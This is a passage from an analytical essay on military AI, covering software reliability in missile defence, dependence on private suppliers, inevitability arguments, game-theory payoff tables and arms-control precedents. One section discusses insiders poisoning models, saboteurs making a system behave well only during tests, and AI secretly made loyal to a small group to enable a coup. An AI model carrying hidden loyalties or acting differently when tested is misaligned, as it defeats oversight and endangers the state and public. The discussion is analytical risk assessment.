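3. The attack would be over before engineers could find the error and correct it.

Parnas recalled in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that programmers had flown to Navy ships by helicopter to repair software. A missile attack leaves no time for that, because a warhead spends 20 to 30 minutes in the middle part of its flight and may be in the final phase for only 40 seconds.

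The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, published *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that December. The report concluded that engineers could develop the technology for the software within several years, but called battle management the "paramount" problem of missile defence. It also criticised the contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as less than 5% of the cost.

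The panel proposed making the parts of the system less dependent on one another. Close coordination, for example to stop two weapons firing at the same missile, would improve performance by only about 20% in the cases the panel examined. Without it, groups of satellites could fight more or less separately, and testing one group would help engineers predict how the rest would perform. The panel compared this with America's nuclear missiles, which nobody had tested all at once either. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80% of the fleet to do so. The panel also wanted engineers to test the real code in many simulated battles.

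John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and a founder of AI research, put more faith in simulation. He wrote that simulated battles could be more complex and stressful than a real attack, and that opponents had "no basis in computer science" for predicting failure (McCarthy, 1985).

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, largely agreed with Parnas. It saw a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real war, and it defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of performance. It noted that the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after years of use and repair. SDI officials replied that the military had already fielded the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship-defence system without testing them completely. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* also rejected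 the office's conclusions.

The panel's comparison with missiles is its best argument, but it holds only if the parts fail independently. If each of 100 interceptors has a 20% chance of failing for its own reasons, the chance that fewer than half of them work is less than one in a billion. But if all 100 run the same program, and there is a 10% chance that it contains an error the enemy's attack will trigger, then there is a 10% chance of losing every interceptor at once, however loosely their commanders coordinate them. The same is true of thousands of drones with identical guidance software, because a trick that fools one will probably fool them all.

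McCarthy was right that a simulation can be harsher than a battle, but it can only include difficulties that someone has thought of. Even conditions that developers presumably know about can cause problems, as when Maven's models struggled with snow in Ukraine.

That failure supports the second step of Parnas's argument, but the overnight retraining that followed counts against the third. In a war that lasts years, engineers can test software in battle and repair it between battles. But each update puts some code or model into battle for the first time, so a system updated every three weeks has about 17 first uses a year. A faulty update does little damage if staff can quickly return to the previous version and that version still works against the enemy's current methods.

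Parnas's argument still holds almost in full for missile defence, where an engagement lasts minutes, and for the opening hours of any war. In longer wars, the engineers who write the updates become nearly as necessary as the troops. If they all work for the supplier, the army can get its software repaired but depends on the supplier to do it.

### The rogue developer

Michael said in March 2026 that a "rogue developer" could "poison the model" so that it failed or misled the military. Nobody has publicly documented such an attack on a military AI model, but the concern is reasonable because an engineer who helps train a widely used model could do at least as much harm as someone who leaks a document, and armed forces screen people who handle secrets.

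Anthropic could not change Claude after delivery, so an insider would have had to tamper with it before the Pentagon tested and installed it. Those tests give some protection, but they are much better at catching ordinary faults than deliberate ones, because a saboteur has a reason to make the system behave well during tests.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a more serious danger. Seizing power by force has normally required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and some of them refuse. Military AI could do much of their work. If a small group had secretly made the AI systems loyal to itself, the systems would appear to serve the state until the group needed them. The group might be a company's leaders or senior officials, in which case screening the engineers would not help.

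The danger from builders today depends on how much force their systems can use without people. Maven recommends targets, but people still approve them and crews still carry out most attacks. A language model with a hidden loyalty could distort the reports that officers read, but it could not occupy a capital. The danger would be much greater in a force with many autonomous weapons running on one company's software. Mathematical proofs would offer limited protection, because they can show that a program meets its specification but not that a large learned model has no hidden loyalty.

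If a contract requires the supplier to remove safeguards for any lawful use, the model may no longer refuse an order that some soldiers would have questioned. The official who gives the order will usually also be the one who calls it lawful.

### States that buy from abroad

A foreign buyer has to trust both the supplier and the supplier's government. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Palantir's Maven software for its operational headquarters. A US government order could stop Palantir from sending updates or providing support. If NATO runs the software on its own computers, the existing version should keep working for a while, as would a language model stored on them.

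Kliman (2026) writes in *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* that many European governments are weighing the benefits of American defence technology against the risks of dependence. They are increasingly concerned about control over data. They have also been more cautious than the United States about using AI for targeting, so a European army that buys an American platform may get a way of choosing targets that its own government would not have designed.

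The American F-35 fighter has caused a similar worry. In March 2025, amid rumours that Washington could disable allies' aircraft remotely, the Pentagon office that manages the F-35 said there was no "kill switch". But most allies rely on the United States for spare parts, software updates and much of the data that helps the aircraft recognise enemy radars. Without those, an F-35 would still fly, but less often as parts ran out. Its data on enemy radars would also gradually go out of date.

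Ukrainian and Russian drone manufacturers depend on Chinese parts, and American firms have done so too. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which bought its batteries there. Skydio began rationing customers to one battery per drone and did not expect new suppliers until the following spring. That puts R at about six months for a part far simpler than an AI model. Relying on China also carries a different kind of risk, because China might side with the enemy in a war, whereas the United States and its European allies at least plan to fight together.

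Kliman advises governments to stop treating sovereignty as all or nothing. For example, a government could insist on keeping its data at home and being able to operate a weapon without foreign permission, but accept an engine made abroad. This is more realistic than trying to make everything itself, because Europe cannot quickly replace all the American equipment it relies on. It is also hard to tell which country a supplier belongs to. By Kliman's figures, American investors provided over a third of the nearly $9 billion invested in European defence technology companies in 2025.

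### The argument for private supply

Supporters of private supply argue that companies build better systems because they compete for customers and risk their own money. Investors put $14.2 billion into American defence start-ups in 2025, nearly three times as much as the year before, according to Kliman. Developers of general-purpose models can also spread their costs across many users. If a model costs $10 billion to develop and the military accounts for 1% of its use, the military's share is $100 million. The military also benefits because millions of other users have already found faults in the model. A defence ministry could not easily match either advantage by itself.

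The wartime record gives this view some support. Commercial companies built Maven and retrained its models overnight, while the government's programme for secure military GPS has faced long delays. But contractors did much of the work on that programme too, so the delays are evidence of slow government management more than evidence against public ownership.

In this view, the government can also keep control of AI that private companies supply, as long as it chooses the suppliers and writes the contracts. Google's terms for Gemini give the company no veto over lawful use. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it could turn to other companies, although Toh and Mullins thought it was still unclear in late October whether those companies' models could adequately replace Claude.

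### The argument that private supply cedes public control

Toh and Mullins reply that competition has often failed to bring the expected benefits. During the Second World War, government planners set prices, allocated scarce materials and dictated terms to industry. From the late 1970s, the government increasingly gave up its own capacity to build weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases because it believed commercial firms would be faster and cheaper. After the Cold War, defence companies merged into a few dominant firms, and costs did not fall.

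One argument is that the military mostly rents its AI, so it has limited ability to inspect or control the models and data behind its decisions. This matters for democracy as well as efficiency. Voters can remove a government that uses a weapon badly, but they cannot vote on who runs SpaceX and seldom see the full text of an AI contract. A ministry that has lost its engineers may not be able to tell whether a supplier's claims are true.

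Michael shares part of this worry. Toh and Mullins quote him saying that the military's rules cannot be "in the hands of one private company". But he wants to solve this by hiring more companies, while Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise.

The argument for private supply is most convincing where buyers can still choose, as they can with language models. Several companies sell capable ones, and the Pentagon has used that competition to get the terms it wanted. The argument against private supply is most convincing for Maven, where competition puts much less pressure on the supplier because 100,000 people work on the platform and it is budgeted as permanent.

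### What would reduce the builders' power?

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Refusal, withdrawal, high prices | More testing; does little if all work through one platform |
| Government-owned data and models | Lock-in, withdrawal | Large upfront cost; models fall behind without further training |
| Open-weight models | Withdrawal, terms of use | The enemy can study the same model; the buyer has to maintain it |
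| In-house engineers | Lack of knowledge, slow repairs | Hard to recruit; they need access to the supplier's code |

The remedy the Pentagon has adopted is to have several suppliers. In the podcast interview that Ma reported, Michael said he wanted all the leading companies on "the same exact terms because I need redundancy". In comments quoted by CSIS, he conceded that connecting each model to classified systems takes a lot of work.

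Using AI from several companies makes it more likely that an insider will sabotage at least one model. If each company has a 1% chance of employing someone who does this, the chance that it happens in at least one of eight companies is about 8%. But the sabotage would affect only part of the military's work, and staff could compare one model's answers with another's. Several suppliers are probably safer than one, provided that somebody makes those comparisons.

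Government ownership makes most sense for data. If the Pentagon kept its target records in a format it controlled and any supplier could read, leaving Maven would be much cheaper. Toh and Mullins give priority to these data systems and accept that the government would have to absorb some inefficiency and upfront cost. Owning a whole frontier model would be far more expensive, but the government could afford smaller ones. CSIS notes that the government's own National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has been responsible for producing computer-vision models for Maven.

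The developer of an open-weight model publishes its adjustable values, so anyone can download and run it. No supplier can then withdraw the model or enforce a usage policy on a classified network. The military would have to host, test and adapt the model itself, and it could not be sure what the developer had trained into it, which would be a serious problem if the best available model came from a rival country. An open-weight model is therefore more attractive as a backup for summarising reports and searching documents than as the main system for targeting.

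In-house engineers would help limit nearly every form of power the builders hold, because they could test a supplier's claims, make urgent repairs and manage a change of supplier. Hiring 200 of them at a full cost of $300,000 each would cost the Pentagon $60 million a year, less than 3% of the $2.3 billion it requested for Maven and the related system. Recruiting them would be difficult, since AI companies can pay far more. The engineers would also need the legal right to read and change software that Palantir owns. The Pentagon would have to negotiate that right before renewing a licence, because Palantir has little reason to grant it once the money is committed.

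## Why do many hold that militaries must adopt AI?

Many officers, executives and scholars think militaries have to use AI, although a military with several suppliers has some choice over whose AI it uses.

### Four claims about inevitability

People who call military AI inevitable may mean any of four things:

1. Armed forces will use AI for some of their work.
2. Commanders will plan and direct operations mainly through AI.
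3. Weapons will choose and attack targets without a person's approval.
4. Armed forces will come to depend on AI.

The first claim has already come true. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, because so many other technologies can use it. An army that uses electricity everywhere, as any modern army must, can still decide against a particular electrical weapon, so the comparison gives little support to the third claim.

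Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, go much further. They write that AI surpassing human decision-making in war is "inevitable". In a companion essay, they call the development and use of AI that kills without human intervention "probably inevitable". This second prediction is about what governments will allow, and they could refuse to let a machine fire even if it planned better than every general.

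Few people argue for the fourth claim directly. It doesn't require the third, since a headquarters could depend on Maven while people still approved every strike.

### States that decline lose to states that do not

The most common argument is that a military that doesn't adopt AI will fall behind rivals that do. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". In *Foreign Affairs*, Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argue from history. In the American Revolution, soldiers could fire a volley and then charge with bayonets because they reached the British before the British had reloaded. By the Civil War, rifles were more accurate and much faster to load, so an army that kept the old tactics would have charged into far heavier fire.

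Palantir made the argument more bluntly in an April 2026 manifesto based on a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and a colleague. The manifesto warned that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about AI weapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*). Hartung (2025), in *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy—They’re Bloodthirsty*, objects to making a "supposedly more efficient way to build killing machines" a national purpose. Palantir sells AI weapons systems, which is a reason to examine its argument closely, but people with nothing to sell make it too.

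Hill and Gerras give three reasons why Russia and China in particular would pursue military AI. Their working-age populations are shrinking, so machines could replace missing recruits. Their rulers may fear a coup, and autonomous weapons would let them rely less on soldiers who could turn against them. Both governments also fear an American lead.

History offers some support. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, studied the spread of 20 technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about 200 years. Countries adopted them faster when power was spread more evenly among states. Milner and Solstad explain that established industries usually lobby against new technology, and governments are more willing to override them when they fear falling behind a rival. Stalin expressed this fear in 1931 when he said, "We are 50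 or 100 years behind the advanced countries." The study is good evidence that competition speeds up adoption, but it does not show that competition makes any one technology unavoidable, and most of the technologies studied were civilian.

Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, used data on 373 societies over almost 10,000 years before the Industrial Revolution. They describe an "existential pressure" to copy a neighbour's successful weapons, as when farming states had to counter mounted archers from the Eurasian steppe. They did not measure that pressure directly, but they found that world population, links between regions, ironworking and horse riding predicted advances in military technology, while a state's own size and quality of government made little difference. That suggests individual rulers had little influence over the long run. But the researchers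 sampled each region only once a century, so the data might not show a ruler's refusal to adopt a weapon for 50 years.

How much a state loses by waiting depends on how easily it can catch up. Horowitz expects military AI to spread quickly if it comes mainly from commercial research, which would give pioneers only a short lead. AI from secret military research would be harder to copy. Getting a technology first also does not guarantee success. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first thought of its aircraft as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies overtook the British by turning carriers into floating airfields.

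### Allan Dafoe's theory

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, developed the competition argument into a general theory in 2015. Scholars who study single inventions tend to find people arguing and choosing, while those who study whole centuries find trends that nobody chose. Dafoe thinks both can be right, much as wind explains the ripples on the sea and the moon explains the tides. The theory, "military-economic adaptationism", explains the long trends as follows:

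1. A new technology gives every group an option, which each is free to ignore.
2. One group uses it to become richer or stronger.
3. The other groups come under pressure to adopt it too, or lose resources to the first.
4. Over long periods, the ways of living that survive are those that can compete.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, Dafoe said that technology "merely opens the door" and that military and economic competition "forces us through". Competition can push a state to adapt before it loses a war, because governments imagine a defeat and try to prevent it, just as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing the aircraft.

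Dafoe's main case is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers suppressed firearms for roughly 200 years by bringing gunsmiths together and paying them not to make guns. In 1853 an American naval officer, Matthew Perry, arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. Within 15 years a revolution had begun to modernise the country. The interviewer pointed out that Japan could hold out so long partly because it was an island and hard to invade.

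The theory therefore applies only when the technology gives a real advantage, rivals can threaten whoever declines it, and the pressure has time to work. Dafoe concedes that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences governments. Most people would call a treaty on autonomous weapons a success if it lasted as long as Japan's restrictions on guns.

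The theory is also hard to test on recent decisions, because a government that adopts a weapon out of mistaken fear behaves just like one under real pressure. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can treat technology as the cause of events without noticing. Competition also favours whatever works, so if AI with careful human checks wins more wars than AI without them, Dafoe's theory predicts that the checks will spread too.

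Competition could either increase or reduce militaries' dependence on AI. A force that spends 10% of its budget keeping older methods ready has less to spend on AI than a rival that has scrapped them. But if an enemy disables both forces' AI, the one that kept its older methods is more likely to survive.

### People as the delay

The worry that war will become too fast for people is older than today's AI. Adams (2001) raised it in a US Army journal, in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, expressing the same worry: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

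Suppose a staff needs 19 minutes to prepare a strike and an officer needs one minute to approve it, so approval takes 5% of the total time. If AI cuts the preparation to 20 seconds, that same minute becomes 75% of the total, and the officer looks like the main obstacle.

Hill and Gerras think that officers under this pressure will also make the system worse. They compare the officers to two workers in the sitcom *I Love Lucy* who have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up, and end up stuffing the chocolates into their mouths and clothes. Officers who cannot keep up may approve recommendations in bundles, accept them unread, or change the software's settings so that fewer decisions reach them. Humans would then control the system only in name, and the shortcuts would introduce errors that nobody had planned for.

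This is a serious argument, and reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza support it. But it favours removing the officer only if nobody can slow the rate at which targets arrive, which is true of missile defence but not of most planned strikes. The weapon's travel time also matters. If a missile in the example flies for ten minutes, removing the officer shortens the attack by only about 9%.

Many officers learn about speed from the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) of John Boyd, an American fighter pilot. But a force that misreads the situation gains little from acting sooner. An article from CSIS argues that the loop involves more than speed, and that commanders' intuition and flexibility will matter even more once AI starts to produce surprises.

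### Jamming and numbers

A drone that loses contact with its pilot can land, fly home, continue to a target the pilot has already marked, or choose a target itself. Ukraine's success with terminal guidance supports letting drones continue to a marked target, but it doesn't show that they must choose their own. For a fixed target such as a bridge, the drone only needs to find its way there, and over short distances a fibre-optic cable can replace the radio.

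The argument is stronger for long flights against moving targets. If a drone loses its link 100 kilometres before it reaches a missile launcher, the pilot cannot have marked the launcher on the video, so the drone must recognise it or the mission fails. But a force that uses autonomy to escape jamming may become easier to fool. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that enemies will exploit autonomy with poisoned data and deceptive inputs.

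Cheap machines could also outnumber the people available to steer them. A force that wants 10,000 drones in the air at all times, with one pilot each and three shifts a day, needs 30,000 pilots. If one person could supervise 50 drones, the force would need only 600 people. Whether that is possible depends on how often the drones need a human decision. One person can serve at most 60 drones if each needs ten seconds of attention every ten minutes, but only six if each needs it every minute. Drones need decisions most often in heavy fighting, which therefore creates the most pressure to let them decide for themselves and is also when mistakes are most likely.

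Big Think's *Hyperwar* described swarms of thousands of units converging on a target and overwhelming human defenders, which could force other militaries to build their own swarms to survive. It also said that swarms of that size were probably decades away, if they came at all.

### Small steps

Annett and Giordano describe how a military could also hand over control without any enemy forcing it to. At first, AI sorts data and makes recommendations, and people decide. Later it filters the information and narrows the options before anyone sees them, so the officer becomes a supervisor. Eventually people exercise their authority mainly in advance, when they design and authorise the system.

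Each handover to AI can be reasonable, as when analysts stop checking labels that have been correct for a year. But if each one removes a fifth of the remaining human work, ten handovers leave about 11% of it, even though nobody proposed so large a cut.

This argument comes closest to showing that dependence itself is likely, because each step makes it harder to go back. Dafoe's interview includes the civilian example of American cities, which became hard to make walkable after planners spread them out for cars. But Dafoe also thinks people often exaggerate how far early choices lock in a technology.

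The argument is weakest in assuming that officers compare each step only with the one before. They could instead compare it with the starting point, for example through yearly tests without AI. Annett and Giordano also call for continuous checks against real conditions, but expect hurried commanders to be tempted to skip them.

### Two payoff tables

Hill and Gerras appeal to "simple game theory" to predict that Russia and China will feel compelled to build AI that makes lethal decisions. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to adopt weapons that select their own targets. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

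| | B restrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by holding back. If B adopts, A gets 1 by adopting and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by adopting in either case, and so does B. They end up with 1 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back, a situation game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma.

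A few different numbers change the result:

| | B restrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A adopts** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best to hold back if B does, because 4 is more than 3, and to adopt if B adopts. Mutual restraint and mutual adoption are both stable, so A's choice depends on how much it trusts B to hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p to A on average, and adoption is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better only if p is more than two-thirds.

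Karp has made statements that fit each table. He told Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, that he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints if "we knew China and Russia and Iran wouldn't build them". That view fits the second table, and someone who holds it puts p close to zero. But in a statement to the US Senate, Karp urged the country to seize its lead "independent of the behavior of America's adversaries", which is closer to the first table. The two statements are compatible if he had different uses in mind, since the Senate statement was about military AI in general.

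The right table probably depends on the use. An army gains from better logistics software even if no rival has it, and the rival loses little, so both will adopt it without much of a dilemma. For weapons that choose their own targets, the table depends largely on how bad it would be if both sides had them. In The New York Times' *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp admits that even the people who build the latest language models don't know how or why the models work. If two opaque systems could start a war by accident, the result of mutual adoption in the first table might be −1 instead of 1. A state whose rival had adopted would then do better to hold back and get 0, so adoption would no longer always be the better choice.

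States that would prefer mutual restraint can still end up in a race. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. If state A builds autonomous interceptors only to protect its bases, state B cannot tell whether the same software could guide an attack. B therefore trusts A less and builds its own, which A takes as proof of hostile intent. Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* predicted this in 2015. Robert Work, a senior Pentagon official, had just warned that losing technical superiority would undermine American deterrence, and the essay replied that rivals would want whatever the United States built.

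Scholars have usually thought this dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a formal model to argue that a greater advantage for the attacker can lead to better outcomes. Cheap attack drones therefore do not necessarily make restraint harder.

Verification could help in both tables, because it raises p in the second and can make cheating unprofitable in the first. Suppose there is a probability q that B would discover A's cheating early enough to adopt too, which would leave A with 1 instead of 4. A would then get 4 − 3q on average from cheating, compared with 3 from restraint. Restraint is better for A if q is more than one-third, so even quite unreliable inspection could be enough.

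Reaching one-third may still be difficult. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone that attacks only what its pilot has marked can look identical to one that chooses its own targets, and a software update could turn one into the other. B would also have to adopt quickly after discovering the cheating, so it would want a design ready in advance, and A might see that preparation as a threat.

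Hill and Gerras expect that arms control will not stop these weapons, but they think it could still prevent a costly arms race. They want the United States to develop the weapons first because, they write, "There is no seat at the arms control table without arms." Developing them first may strengthen the country's bargaining position, but it also gives Russia and China less reason to expect American restraint.

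### The moral case for adoption

Some supporters argue that refusing AI weapons would be wrong even if militaries could safely do so. Marks (2020) argues that developing lethal AI is a moral obligation. In an endorsement of Marks's book, Jay Richards writes that without AI, weapons will be "more rather than less likely to harm and kill non-combatants". If an old weapon would kill ten bystanders and a new one five, a commander who refuses the new one bears some responsibility for the five additional deaths. A machine can also take risks that would otherwise fall on soldiers, and it does not get tired or frightened.

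Hill and Gerras add that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person using an AI that only supports decisions. They cite research in which people rated job applicants as less capable of complex thought and emotion when told that an algorithm had selected the applicants. An officer might likewise feel less for people on a computer's target list. But hiring is very different from war, and the finding would also be a reason to change how the list presents people.

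The main objection is that more precise strikes do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. If AI halves the civilians killed per strike but lets a force carry out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. Precision also helps only if the target is right, and in Minab it was wrong. The moral case mostly supports accurate weapons, which do not always have to choose their own targets.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, accepts that the dilemma "cuts both ways" but insists that leaders must not treat AI as a substitute for conscience. Filler draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that people who decide to use force must carry a moral burden even when their decision to harm is justified. If a weapon did save lives, that burden would be a poor reason to refuse it, but a better reason to make a named person answer for each use.

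## What speaks against inevitability?

States have occasionally refused weapons they knew how to build and could have used in war. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS and his former colleague Lamberth review such cases, from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to modern treaties. They call restraint "the exception rather than the rule", but even a few exceptions count against the view that competition forces everyone to adopt every useful weapon.

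In their account, states want restraint when a weapon seems horrible and adds little military value. They can maintain it when the rule is simple, soldiers can obey it in combat, rivals can see violations, and few countries have to agree. Whether a rule is legally binding seems to make almost no difference. In wartime, armies hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind.

### Weapons that states gave up

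In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. China and the United States had both developed such lasers before the ban took effect in 1998, according to an article in The Conversation by an organiser of a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons. Armies have not fielded them since. But armies gave up little, because they may still use lasers that temporarily dazzle an enemy. The ban shows that states can stop a weapon before it spreads, but not that they would give up one that has no substitute.

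Neutron bombs kill people but leave buildings largely undamaged. The United States planned to deploy them in Europe in the late 1970s but stopped after public protest. France and China tested the weapon in the 1980s, but no country has openly set out to build large numbers. The countries involved held back without a treaty, but they all had other nuclear weapons, so they again gave up little.

Poison gas is a harder case because it has real military value. Even the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it hard to breathe, see and shoot. Germany and Britain bombed each other's cities in the Second World War but did not use gas on each other. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this partly by the simplicity of "no gas". A rule of "some gas" would have raised questions about where and how much, which the two sides could hardly have settled during a war. Fear of retaliation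 also mattered. Germany used gas extensively, but never against powers that could use it in return.

The Soviet Union's cheating on the ban on biological weapons did not force every other country to follow, though it shows how badly restraint can fail when nobody can see a violation. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention, which has no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow admitted the programme only in 1992. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969 and did not restart it when it learned the truth, probably in part because it could deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

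Submarines show that states may abandon a rule that takes away a weapon's main advantage. The law of the sea required a warship to warn a merchant ship and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to give the warning was easy to destroy, and Britain told its merchant crews to ram any they saw. Germany obeyed the rule at first, with lapses, and abandoned it in 1917. In 1941 the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

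A rule that a person must approve every drone attack could fail in the same way, because a jammed drone cannot ask for approval. Scharre and Lamberth think a complete ban on submarines might have worked better than rules on their use. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on one clearly defined type of weapon.

### The landmine treaty and the states that left it

Landmines are the best evidence that armies can give up a weapon they already use. Earlier rules had allowed mines but required armies to protect civilians from them, for example by marking minefields. Many armies ignored those rules, and by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. In 1996 Canada invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 did. They negotiated the treaty outside the UN convention that hosts the current talks on autonomous weapons, where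 a single state can block an agreement.

Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, China and Russia never joined the treaty, but for years they largely avoided using such mines. The treaty's members did keep mines that vehicles set off as a substitute, because the treaty's definition excludes them.

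Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have now left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, the last of them in February 2026. All five border Russia, which has used mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty while the war lasts, though the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. Finland plans to acquire one million landmines (Overton, 2026, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*), nearly nine times the 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed worldwide in 2025 (MAG, 2026, *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now*).

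Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria, so the withdrawals probably explain little of it.

The treaty still has 162 members, so it has not collapsed. But the states that left are among those with the most reason to expect an invasion, and Russia, their likely enemy, had never accepted the ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join would have the same weakness from the start.

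### How AI compares

The table gives a rough comparison, based largely on Scharre and Lamberth's criteria.

| Weapon or system | Military value | Can rivals see a violation? | Who can make it? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Modest, since dazzling does a similar job | Yes, from the injuries | Many states | Ban has held |
| Neutron bombs | Low for a state with other nuclear weapons | Partly | Nuclear powers | Few built, without a treaty |
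| Biological weapons | Uncertain, and hard to control | Hardly | Many states | Most states complied, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Landmines | High along a threatened border | Yes, once an army lays them | Almost any state | Most members have stayed, but five have left |
| Weapons that choose their own targets | High under jamming | Hardly, if only the software differs | Many states and firms | No ban |
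| Decision-support systems | High | Hardly | Few for frontier models, many for simpler ones | No ban under negotiation |

Even supporters of a ban accept that autonomy is useful. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* notes that a weapon without a control link has no signal that could reveal its position.

Verification is the biggest difficulty, since a software update could undo what inspectors had approved. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting features that are visible and hard to change. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. This would be simple and fairly easy to check, but Ukraine could not accept it while relying on piloted drones to hold the front. States could instead regulate behaviour, such as how close a robotic ship may come to other ships. That would work at sea, where others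 can watch, but not inside a headquarters.

Only a few companies make advanced chips, so controls on those chips could limit who trains frontier models. Such controls would do little about the cheap modules that guide drones in Ukraine. Only a few companies make frontier models, too, which should make agreement easier. But Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that these companies can change global security faster than governments can write rules.

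States find it easier to forgo a new weapon than to give up one their forces rely on. Every year of heavier use therefore makes a ban on military AI harder to negotiate, quite apart from what rivals do.

Opponents of restraint would call these difficulties decisive. An article in Time points out that a treaty could disarm only the states that respect law, which would be a disaster if autonomous weapons decided wars. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress that AI could greatly increase a state's power. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control*, a co-author's summary of that paper, adds that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI for both its economy and its wars. That is a good argument against giving up AI altogether, which hardly anyone proposes. It is a much weaker argument against banning one type of weapon, because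 a country could build excellent models and still keep them from choosing whom to kill.

### Eight barriers inside the US military

Even a military that wants AI may take a long time to adopt it. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, introduces eight barriers to AI adoption in the American military with the example of a fitness test that the US Army began developing in 2013 and finalized in 2025. The study draws on interviews with Pentagon officials, Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, and focuses on autonomous drones.

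| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry powerful computers | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as assistants to helicopters | Fades once the fighting shows that old methods fail |
| Bureaucratic processes | A programme meant to deliver thousands of drones by August 2025 delivered hundreds | Shrinks quickly |
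| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial limits | Chinese drones hold 90% of the US commercial market | Output grows, but some parts remain unavailable |
| Testing | A Navy drone helicopter first flew in 2013 and was cleared for operations in 2019 | Faster, but troops still need reliable equipment |
| Integration | A warship's captain put off an AI software update during fighting in 2024 | Still takes months or years |
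| Human oversight | Pilots have waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire | Faster approval, but commanders keep the authority |

Steckler concludes that a total war against an equal enemy would reduce most of these barriers but not all of them. Ukraine's experience supports this. The country cut the approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, but it also trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people still outperformed the available autonomous systems. Ukrainian manufacturers have worked for years to stop using Chinese parts and have not yet succeeded.

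Two theories help explain why money alone doesn't ensure that a military adopts a new technology. According to Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the speed of adoption depends on how much an organisation must change as well as on what the technology costs. The American defence budget reached about $1 trillion in 2026, so the Pentagon can afford drones. Changing who commands them, how units train and which officers win promotion is harder. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the term "innovation fallacy" for the belief that inventing a technology is enough to gain the advantage, when a state also has to spread it through its forces.

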